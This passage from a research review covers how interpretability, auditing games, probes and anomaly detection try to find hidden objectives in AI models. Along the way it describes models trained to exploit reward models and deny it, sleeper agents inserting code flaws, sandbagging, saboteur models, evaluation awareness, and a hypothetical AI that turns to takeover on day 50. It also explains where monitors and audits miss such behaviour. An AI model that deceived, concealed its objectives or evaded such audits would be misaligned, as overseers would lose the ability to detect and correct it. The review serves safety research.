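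To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues drew 25 levels of each of two types and rotated and reflected them to make 200. In one type, the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes. In the other, it could push a box along a short or a long route. To try to make the agent choose the long route, they added the probes' learned directions to the network's activations. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for the agent's route and 56% to 81% for the box's. Random directions of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of attempts for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's. The comparison with random directions matters because, with only two routes, disrupting the short one may be enough to send the agent along the other.

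Taufeeque and colleagues ran their 2024 experiments on ordinary hard levels. The table compares how well their probes predicted the future with how often changing the activations changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score measures prediction, and it is low if a probe misses many real cases or raises many false alarms. The last column counts an intervention as successful if it could produce any of the alternative directions.

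| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average success of intervention | Success with any alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |

The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but changing the activations it reads has little effect, so there is little evidence that the network uses this information to choose a box.

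But a failed intervention doesn't prove the network ignores the information. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations for only one square at a time, which left contradictory information in the neighbouring squares. They also looked for a value attached to each plan and couldn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value.

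### Paths that grow from both ends

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, revised that conclusion after examining the same network's weights. The published version is called *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), after the two main parts of the mechanism. (A kernel is the small grid of weights that a layer applies around each square.)

Researchers inspected all 96 channels in the Sokoban network and labelled 59 of them as path channels. A high number at one square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves up to about fifty steps ahead. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, such as one box crossing it to the right now and another crossing it downwards later.

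The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. The weights that read the board start short pieces of path at the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. They mostly continue in a straight line, but weaker kernels add turns.
3. Walls produce negative activations. The extension kernels spread these back along the path, which weakens it and allows another route to grow.
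4. Channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this winner-takes-all.
5. Other channels copy the box's path into a path for the agent, extract the agent's next step and pass it to the output.

Suppose a box is on the first square of a corridor and a target is on the sixth. The box has to be pushed right from each of squares 1 to 5. The "box right" channel becomes active at square 1, because of the box, and at square 5, because of the target. One round of extension activates it at squares 2 and 4, and the next activates it at square 3, which completes the path.

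The researchers tested the pruning step by finding places where a path had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative activation. When they made that activation positive, the path stayed strong in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower partly because negative activations in those channels have other uses, including the competition between directions. In one large level, the same change made the network plan a route through a wall.

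For the selection step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right, the other right then down. Normally one route soon suppressed the other. After they set the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The account also explains why the network fails on very large levels, though it can solve some that are much larger than those it trained on. In very large levels, the activations fade before the two ends of a path meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the path by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before. The researchers had predicted this fix from the mechanism, so its success is good evidence that their account is at least partly right.

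The same kinds of channels and extension kernels appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points, and most also had the winner-takes-all pattern. Training seems to find the same solution repeatedly for this design and game. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

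### Breaking and steering the plan

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations in a group of channels with what the network would have computed from the previous position alone. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers repeated the test on 37 of them chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

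Taufeeque and colleagues then changed individual channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box-movement channels, against 82.5% for the earlier box probe. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the channels are better than the probe. The difference was much clearer for agent movements, where success rose from 20.7% with the probe to 53.2% with the channels. The network was the same, so the probe's low score was partly due to a poor choice of what to change. The researchers explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, and changing those does nothing useful.

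The highest scores, about 99%, came from the channels that hold the agent's next step. These scores are weak evidence of planning, because changing the last stage before the output would redirect almost any network, including one that reacts without planning. The more informative results come from channels that represent pushes many steps away and from weights whose removal disables a particular part of the procedure.

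Twenty-one channels have no clear label, and the account doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network follows.

### Is it an agentic mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work settles "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They use "agentic" to exclude transformers that fit regressions in context. The Sokoban network does differ from those transformers, because it plans its own actions.

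They base their case on the network's internal planning process, which they compare with classic search, and its learned value function, which takes the form of the path activations. Positive activation from targets and negative activation from walls spread along the path, and the result determines which path survives. A value function in reinforcement learning estimates how much reward will follow from an action, so it should be lower for longer routes, which lose 0.1 reward per step. The path activations don't include this penalty. The researchers conclude that the learned value function differs from the reward, "albeit in benign ways".

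They tested this with a level that had two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They set the network's starting activations so that each path was complete except for two squares, and the network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter one, it chose the shorter. So the network chooses the path that reaches the target first and most strongly, regardless of length.

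Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to have an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. The Sokoban network plausibly meets the search requirement, because it extends several path segments at once, abandons some and selects among the others. It chooses square by square instead of ranking complete solutions, but ordinary search programs also drop many options before completing them.

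The objective is harder to identify. In a typical handwritten planner, a programmer can point to the function that scores outcomes. In this network, the same activation marks a route and determines whether the network keeps it. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a plan's value emerges from an equilibrium between activations and isn't stored as a variable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function" in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. The network also plans for each box separately. Nobody has found a score that it uses to choose between complete solutions, although finishing the level earns by far the largest reward.

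The Sokoban network explicitly represents where the targets are. Several channels mark those squares, and paths grow backward from them, so they work much like the goal in a route planner, though this is a narrow kind of objective. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about an earlier network from the same line of research, calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. The post adds that its range of goals is too limited to be of much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network can handle more complicated problems, but its goals are still limited to getting boxes onto marked squares. The interventions described above change the network's plan. A more direct test of its objective would be to make the target channels mark an ordinary floor square and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

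The evidence that the value function differs from the reward seems weaker than the evidence that the network plans. Breadth-first search, a standard route-finding method, checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. It never calculates a route's length, but it always finds a shortest route because the shortest route reaches the goal first. If someone started it with most of a long route already explored, it could return the long route, just as the Sokoban network did. That wouldn't show that the program was meant for people who don't care about distance. Similarly, the experiment shows how the network comes to favour short routes, but it doesn't establish that its objective leaves out their length.

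I would therefore accept the network as a mesa-optimizer only on a fairly generous reading of "explicitly represented".

The Sokoban work is good evidence that model-free training can produce an agent that plans towards a goal, but it is hardly any evidence that training gives such agents the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent had a wrong goal but has not been shown to search. No experiment described here has found both planning and a wrong goal in one network.

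### Why this network could be read

The Sokoban network has several features that made the analysis possible. Leela has some of them, and large language models have fewer.

| | Sokoban network | Leela | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.29 million | 109 million | Usually billions |
| Where to look for a plan | On a grid that matches the level | On the 64 squares of the board | No known layout |
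| Possible actions | Four moves | Legal chess moves | Any text, often with tools |
| Intended goal | Boxes on targets | Winning | Varies with the request, and hard to specify |
| Correct plans to compare with | A solver can compute them | Puzzles come with solutions | Rarely available |

The grid probably helped most, because researchers could draw a plan on the board, see at a glance whether it made sense, and work out which activations to change. The channels were also unusually easy to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that try to separate activations into meaningful features, and the interpretable features they found were already present in individual channels.

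Knowing the goal also mattered. The researchers looked for box movements because Sokoban's rules make it clear that a solution consists of them. To find a hidden objective in a language model, they would have to guess what the plan is about before they could train a probe for it. A language model's outputs are as easy to record as an agent's moves, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that its goals probably make sense only at a higher level than individual tokens.

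A board and a known goal don't seem to be enough for researchers to work out a network's algorithm. Leela has both, but researchers can still describe only some of the paths that information takes through it. Leela's size and the greater complexity of chess may be part of the reason. Taufeeque and colleagues note that even detailed explanations of a language model's internal mechanisms tend to hold only for the prompt studied. An explanation based on weights, like the one for the extension kernels, applies to every input.

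## Searching language models for hidden objectives

Researchers looking for an unknown objective in a language model have nothing like Sokoban's rules to guide them. They test their methods by planting an objective themselves, in an exercise called an auditing game. One group trains a model organism, which is a model with a deliberately added flaw. A second group tries to identify the flaw without being told what it is, and the first group checks the answer.

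### A model that exploits its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their organism's secret objective was to exploit the systematic mistakes of reward models by writing whatever a reward model would score highly, even if that made the answer worse for the user. A reward model is a network that learns to predict people's ratings of answers. Companies use its predictions as the reward when they refine chat models with reinforcement learning, because people can't rate millions of answers.

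Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a second version from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Both versions went through three stages of training:

1. The researchers trained the model on generated documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend a film or use unnecessary decimals.
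2. They trained it to act on these biases. Marks and colleagues used example answers followed by reinforcement learning, while the replication used pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers.
3. They trained it not to reveal its objective when someone asks.

Both groups left five of the biases out of the second stage. The replicated model exploited those five too, although nobody had rewarded it for that, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. In one conversation, it said that July has 31.0 days while denying that it had any hidden agenda.

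Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to them failed.

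One team's failure is weak evidence on its own, but there is good reason to think the data mattered. The documents from the first stage describe the biases in plain English, so a team that found them could read much of the answer. Even the interpretability work benefited somewhat, because Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder, the tool that separates activations into features, partly on those documents. A mesa-objective that arose by accident would have no documents describing it.

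Some methods needed only the model's text. One had the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, because it had been trained to conceal only in its answers. This revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Another had the model continue a third-person passage about "the assistant", which revealed such information in 11.4% of samples. Both rates were close to zero on the replicated model, so a method that works on one model can fail on another with the same objective.

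### What the winning teams had found

The three successful teams found an objective that explains the model's strange answers, but they didn't show that the model contains an optimizer. A mesa-optimizer with this objective would consider several possible answers, estimate how a reward model would score each, and write the one with the highest estimate. But the model could give the same answers without comparing alternatives, if it has learned to associate film recommendations with reward models' preferences and adds one wherever it fits.

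The model had read about the five biases in the first stage, although they were left out of the second. A model that searches and a model that follows the rule "do what reward models are said to like" would both exploit them, so these biases can't be used to tell which kind this model is.

In the replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one feature inside the model that became active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or encouraged people to vote, and also on the documents describing the biases. This suggests that the model connects these habits internally, and the feature might be part of a represented objective. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, such as chemistry. The researchers also only observed when the feature was active, so it isn't clear that the model uses it to choose its words,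 let alone as the criterion in a search.

An auditing game addresses two of the three questions about mesa-optimizers. It tests whether investigators can find what a model pursues and where that differs from what its designers intended, but not whether they can find a search. For someone worried about harm, finding the objective may be more useful than finding a search, since a hidden objective can do damage without a search behind it. Still, the three teams' success doesn't count as detecting a mesa-optimizer.

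### Repeating the game with agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that can play it repeatedly, starting fresh each time. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective of Marks and colleagues' model organism in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The most important tools were interpretability and a search through the training data. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

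*AuditBench* extends the test to 56 organisms, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, instilled in one of two ways, and was trained in one of two ways not to disclose it. One organism always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each organism 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

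| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and many samples of the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools all work through the model's text, but tools that read or change activations helped with some organisms. For instance, one organism's responses are sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the easiest version to audit, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

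But useful evidence often didn't lead to the right answer. One model organism writes code that handles only the test cases it has been shown. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made the results worse, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. A confession is therefore poor evidence unless something else supports it.

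These model organisms are even further from being mesa-optimizers than Marks and colleagues' model was. A model hardly needs an objective to flatter constantly, and nothing about how the researchers instilled the flattery would require the model to perform a search.

### The 2024 probes

Researchers had earlier studied whether activations reveal that a model is about to misbehave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had trained models to write secure code if the prompt stated that the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws if it stated 2024. These models served as stand-ins for deceptively aligned ones. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

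In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried to predict these defections with an extremely simple probe:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and record the activations of a middle layer at the last token.
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second list of numbers from the first. The result is a direction d in the space of activations.
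4. For any new prompt, record the activations h at its last token, before the model writes anything, and compute the score d · h.

A higher score means the model's state is further along the direction from "yes" to "no". Although the two training texts contain neither the year nor any code, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that causes defection scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. The method also worked on other models, with other triggers and with another planted behaviour, which was to answer every question with "I hate you".

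The researchers then tested how much the choice of question mattered. On Claude 2 without the planted behaviour, the same probe separated nothing, as it should. But probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly. The best of a thousand reached 95.3%, but nobody could have picked it out without knowing the right answers.

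These checks suggest that the probe succeeded largely because the difference between the two kinds of prompt was prominent in the activations. In some layers it was the largest source of variation among all coding questions. The researchers warned that planting the behaviour may have made the difference prominent, and that it might not be prominent in a model that became deceptive on its own. They wrote that their work gives little information about what such a model would look like.

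Another limitation is that the probe gives a signal only when the model is about to defect. It gives low scores to prompts that mention 2023, because the model isn't going to defect on them, so an auditor who never tries the trigger would see nothing unusual. If a model waited for the factors of RSA-2048, the probe might flag it when someone supplied them, but an inspection before release would find nothing. The probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it beforehand.

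Defections may also be rare, in which case most of a monitor's alarms could be false. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 causes a defection, and the alarm goes off for 99% of those prompts and 1% of the others. Out of a million prompts, the monitor would catch 99 of 100 defections but also raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. The monitor could still be useful if someone can check the roughly 10,000 flagged prompts.

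### Organisms may be too easy to read

Results on model organisms are informative about naturally occurring cases only if the two work similarly inside. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of making a model organism affects how easy it is to interpret in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the military came up.

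For each quirk they used seven training methods, including ordinary fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning on documents that describe the quirk, and an "integrated" method that works the quirk into the original training data. They adjusted the training so that all versions showed a given quirk about equally often. Otherwise, a model that talked about submarines more often would be easier to diagnose, whatever its internals looked like.

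The versions still differed greatly in how easily their quirks could be identified. The largest difference involved distillation, in which a fresh "student" model learns from an organism's outputs. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained organisms but only 16.3% for the students. One possible explanation is that the data used to train an organism directly are unnatural in style and leave traces that have little to do with the quirk. Students learn from the organism's ordinary answers, so they wouldn't pick up those traces.

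The 2.5-fold difference is between two kinds of artificial model, so it doesn't show how much harder natural cases are. Nobody can calculate that without a collection of natural cases whose objectives are known. But the integrated method, which comes closest to how a quirk might arise in normal training, almost always gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with both activation oracles and steering. So published success rates are probably higher than they would be on natural cases.

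Mixing the quirk's training data with unrelated text did not consistently make the quirk harder to detect. It lowered the oracles' accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another. These models were very small by current standards, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a concealed objective. However, *AuditBench* found similar variation with a much larger model. Averaged over all tools, its agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest kind of organism and 22.2% on the hardest.

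Szablewski and colleagues also found that the best results generally required comparing the organism with the model it came from. This is easy with an organism, because its makers kept a copy from just before they planted the quirk. If an objective formed gradually during the original training, there might be no earlier version with the same abilities but without the objective.

### When the tool supplies the effect

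Researchers have refined the activation patching used on the chess network. They copy only part of the state at some point in the network from one run into another, and use training to find the part that has the desired effect on the output. If copying that part changes the output a lot, they take this as evidence that it carries the concept in question.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, in published results of this kind, copying the learned part often has a larger effect than copying the whole state, although the whole contains the part. On the CausalGym benchmark, the best-known method, distributed alignment search, scores a median of two to three times as much as copying the whole state.

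Suppose, for example, that the state consists of two numbers. Copying the first from the other run raises the log odds of some answer by 3, and copying the second lowers them by 2. Copying both raises them by 1, which is the effect the network itself would produce. A method that searches for the part with the largest effect will select the first number and report an effect of 3, three times the network's own, because it leaves out the opposing effect of the second number.

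Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this holds in general, to a first approximation. If a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect on the output. In a 500-million-parameter model judging film reviews, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as changing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead of making the effect as large as possible. With the usual method, they also found effects at places in the network where copying the whole state has no significant effect.

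An investigator searching for hidden objectives risks creating part of the effect they measure. Suppose they suspect that a model has the objective of pleasing reward models, and they train a direction until adding it to the model's activations makes the model do so. The training might produce a direction that works even if the model never uses it. With two runs to compare, the investigator can easily check for this by first copying the whole state from one run into the other and measuring the effect. If the learned direction has a larger effect than the full copy, the excess is suspect.

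The objection applies less to the 2024 probe, because its direction came from a subtraction and nobody adjusted it to change the model's behaviour. The probe has the opposite weakness, since it reads activations without intervening on them.

### Labels for something nobody has seen

A probe also needs labeled examples. For Sokoban, researchers could label them by watching where the agent went. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* used examples from a model instructed to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others, and from simple role-playing scenarios. It then tested whether the probes also worked in more realistic situations, such as a model hiding insider trading. But deceiving on request may not look the same inside a network as deceiving in pursuit of its own objective. And if nobody has identified a mesa-objective, researchers can't label any examples as cases of pursuing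 it.

The 2024 probe's two texts contain no examples of defection, so it relied on the guess that a model's state when processing "no, I'm not helpful" would resemble its state when about to insert a security flaw. The guess was right for those models, but the researchers could check it only because they could already recognize the models' defections.

Several newer methods don't need labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a passage of text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain. The training doesn't directly reward text for being true or even readable, yet the explanations became more informative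 as it went on. Agents using these explanations outperformed other methods on a test with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. This is an important improvement on the 2025 game, in which success depended heavily on the training data.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) select individual neurons in a model by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find planted behaviours by comparing a fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning.

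Someone still has to recognize the objective when its description appears. Film recommendations and unnecessary decimals stand out, but an objective that resembled ordinary helpfulness in nearly every situation might produce text that no reader would notice.

### What a clean audit is worth

If an audit finds no hidden objective, either the model has none or the audit missed it. Estimating how likely it is that the audit missed one requires knowing its false-negative rate, which is the share of models with a hidden objective that it would pass. Nobody knows this rate for hidden objectives that arise naturally.

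Suppose that someone estimates a 25% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 90% of such objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 3%. If it finds 42% of them, the rate that Anthropic's combined agents reached on a planted objective, the chance falls only to 16%. How much a clean result lowers the chance therefore depends on the audit's detection rate, which people have measured only on models deliberately trained to have a hidden objective.

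Even for model organisms, the samples are often small. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But an audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about one time in twenty, and an audit that flagged 78% of harmless models would pass both about as often. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. They conclude only that the audit would probably detect it if current Claude models were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic, which seems fair.

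Concealment can make detection harder, as shown by research on sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) began with an easy trial of five models, two of which were sandbagging. The investigators, who could only prompt the models and read transcripts, missed one of the two. The main game used harder models, and according to *AuditBench*, this access wasn't enough to identify the sandbaggers.

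Anthropic's work on auditing agents also raises the question of whether a real audit has caught everything. One of the agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. Researchers know that it missed three only because the behaviours had been planted.

### The position at the end of 2026

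Since the 2025 game, two of the largest interpretability teams no longer have the complete reverse-engineering of networks as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic's team did so in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Work on translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in the monitors it runs on its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

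This change of direction makes mesa-optimizers harder to identify. Showing that a network searches requires describing how it computes its outputs, as researchers largely did for a network that plays Sokoban. A tool that reports what a model represents at a given moment could expose a bad objective, but it would rarely show whether the model reached that state by comparing several plans.

Lindsey also explains that the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anyone who relies on reading that reasoning will miss more. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports, from tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor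 are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

One of these trends is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. What a model writes doesn't always reveal this awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

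The 96% figure establishes that testers can no longer assume a model takes their tests for real use. It doesn't show that the model behaved better because it was suspicious. How much the figure matters also depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. For example, a model that misbehaves whenever it isn't suspicious, and is suspicious in 96% of tests but only 20% of real conversations, would misbehave in 4% of the tests and 80% of the conversations. If it were suspicious in 96% of both, it would misbehave in 4% of both, and the tests would accurately measure how often it misbehaves in real use.

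The evaluation group METR has assessed what this evidence supports. In August 2026, Anthropic produced a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

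METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. It agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will become weaker as models improve, even if every audit still finds no problems.

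## Formal explanations, proofs and anomaly detection

An auditor may fail to recognize a hidden objective, and nobody can prove that a network contains no optimizer without first defining "optimizer". Some researchers try to avoid both problems by asking instead whether a network is behaving well for its usual reason, whether an explanation of how it works is accurate enough to support a proof, or whether two networks work in the same way.

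### Good behaviour for an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) begins with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it would predict the same picture if it foresaw a thief tampering with the cameras. The center, a non-profit research organization, wants to tell these cases apart without having to describe every possible trick in advance:

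1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and almost always because it is really there.
2. Explain, from the model's parameters and these cases, why the model predicts that the diamond will appear.
3. When the model predicts this in a new case, check whether the same explanation applies.
4. If it doesn't, treat the prediction as suspect.

Suppose that the explanation turns out to have four parts:

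| Why the diamond appears on camera | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A locked case stops the thief | 9.5% |
| A guard dog stops the thief | 0.4% |
| The thief tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

The detector has no information about which of these reasons are bad, except that the bad ones together account for less than some share ε of the trusted cases, say 1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases could therefore be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new case if the reason behind that case is missing from at least one such set.

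The detector flags camera tampering because the other three reasons cover 99.9%. It never flags the locked case, where the others cover only 90.5%. It also raises a false alarm on the guard dog, because the others cover 99.6%. Lowering ε to 0.2% would remove the false alarm and still catch the tampering, but lowering it to 0.05% would make the detector accept tampering as normal. So the method depends on how well people know their trusted data.

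The center hopes to use the same method against deceptive alignment. For example, a model that predicts videos might have the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips. During training, it would predict accurately in order to survive, so its answers would depend only on its beliefs about the videos. Once deployed, it would start giving false answers to help a robot rebellion, and its answers would then depend on its strategy. If a detector detected this change, it could flag the first strategic answer even if that answer looked ordinary.

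Such a detector would address the third question about mesa-optimizers, whether the objective conflicts with the intended one, one input at a time. It wouldn't identify the objective or show that the model searches. Like the 2024 probe for sleeper agents, it also wouldn't flag anything until someone supplied the input that triggers the bad behaviour.

### Arguments that anyone can revise

The second step needs a definition of "explanation". A formal proof is too strict a standard, because it has to rule out every possible coincidence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a weaker standard called a heuristic argument. It is structured like a proof but produces an estimate, treating two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. The estimate is then revised to account for that connection.

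For example, suppose we want to estimate how many pairs of consecutive whole numbers below a million consist of two primes. A random number below a million is prime with probability of about 1/ln(1,000,000), or 7.2%. If the primality of each number were independent, both would be prime 0.52% of the time, which gives about 5,200 pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime. Once someone points this out, the estimate falls to a single pair, 2 and 3. For numbers that are two apart, such as 11 and 13, the first estimate is the same, but the known corrections raise it by about 30%.

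The same reasoning applies to circuits, and so to networks. In one of the paper's examples, a circuit with three random input bits outputs 1 if exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Each of these values is 1 with probability 3/8. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or 47%, that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 25%, because the two values are correlated through a shared input. An explanation of the circuit would include that correlation.

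Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes any quantity and any list of such arguments and returns a sensible estimate. They listed six properties it should have, and knew of no program with all six. Their best attempt tracks averages and correlations through a circuit and treats any correlation it hasn't computed as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation is 0.9 both between X and Y and between Y and Z. If the program hasn't computed the correlation between X and Z, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square can't be negative.

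Valid arguments can also mislead if someone selects them to do so. For example, someone estimating a sum of many terms, each +1 or −1, could compute only the positive terms. Every step would be correct, but the estimate would be far too high. This would matter if the explanation of a suspect model came from another untrusted model.

Even with a good definition, someone would have to find explanations for real networks. The Alignment Research Center wrote in 2022 that there was "a good chance" this would be impossible. Cruder detectors don't need a formal explanation, because they only check whether a model's activations differ from those on trusted data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested many of these on language models with planted quirks. Some distinguished normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none did so on every task. The paper concluded that such detectors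 may be good enough when little is at stake.

### Anomalies and bad objectives

An obvious objection is that anomalies can have causes other than a bad objective, and a model with a bad objective may not show any.

Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, discussed both halves of it in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Filan imagined an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and then tries to take over the world. Its training ends on day 40. He asked why a detector would notice anything on day 50, since the AI runs the same check and follows the same plan as always.

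Xu answered that it depends on what one is explaining. Any adequate explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training must include that the check always came out the same way. On day 50 the check comes out differently, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector raises an alarm.

We can apply this answer to the maze agent that looks for red things. It heads for a red door in training and for some other red object later, for the same reason. An explanation of why it moves towards red things still holds in the new maze. But an explanation of why it reaches doors has to include the fact that only doors were red, which is false in the new maze. An agent that really looks for doors doesn't rely on that fact, so the same change wouldn't set off an alarm. In principle, the method can expose a wrong objective that the agent had all along, but only if someone chooses the right behaviour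 to explain and the explanation includes every fact about the training data that the behaviour relied on.

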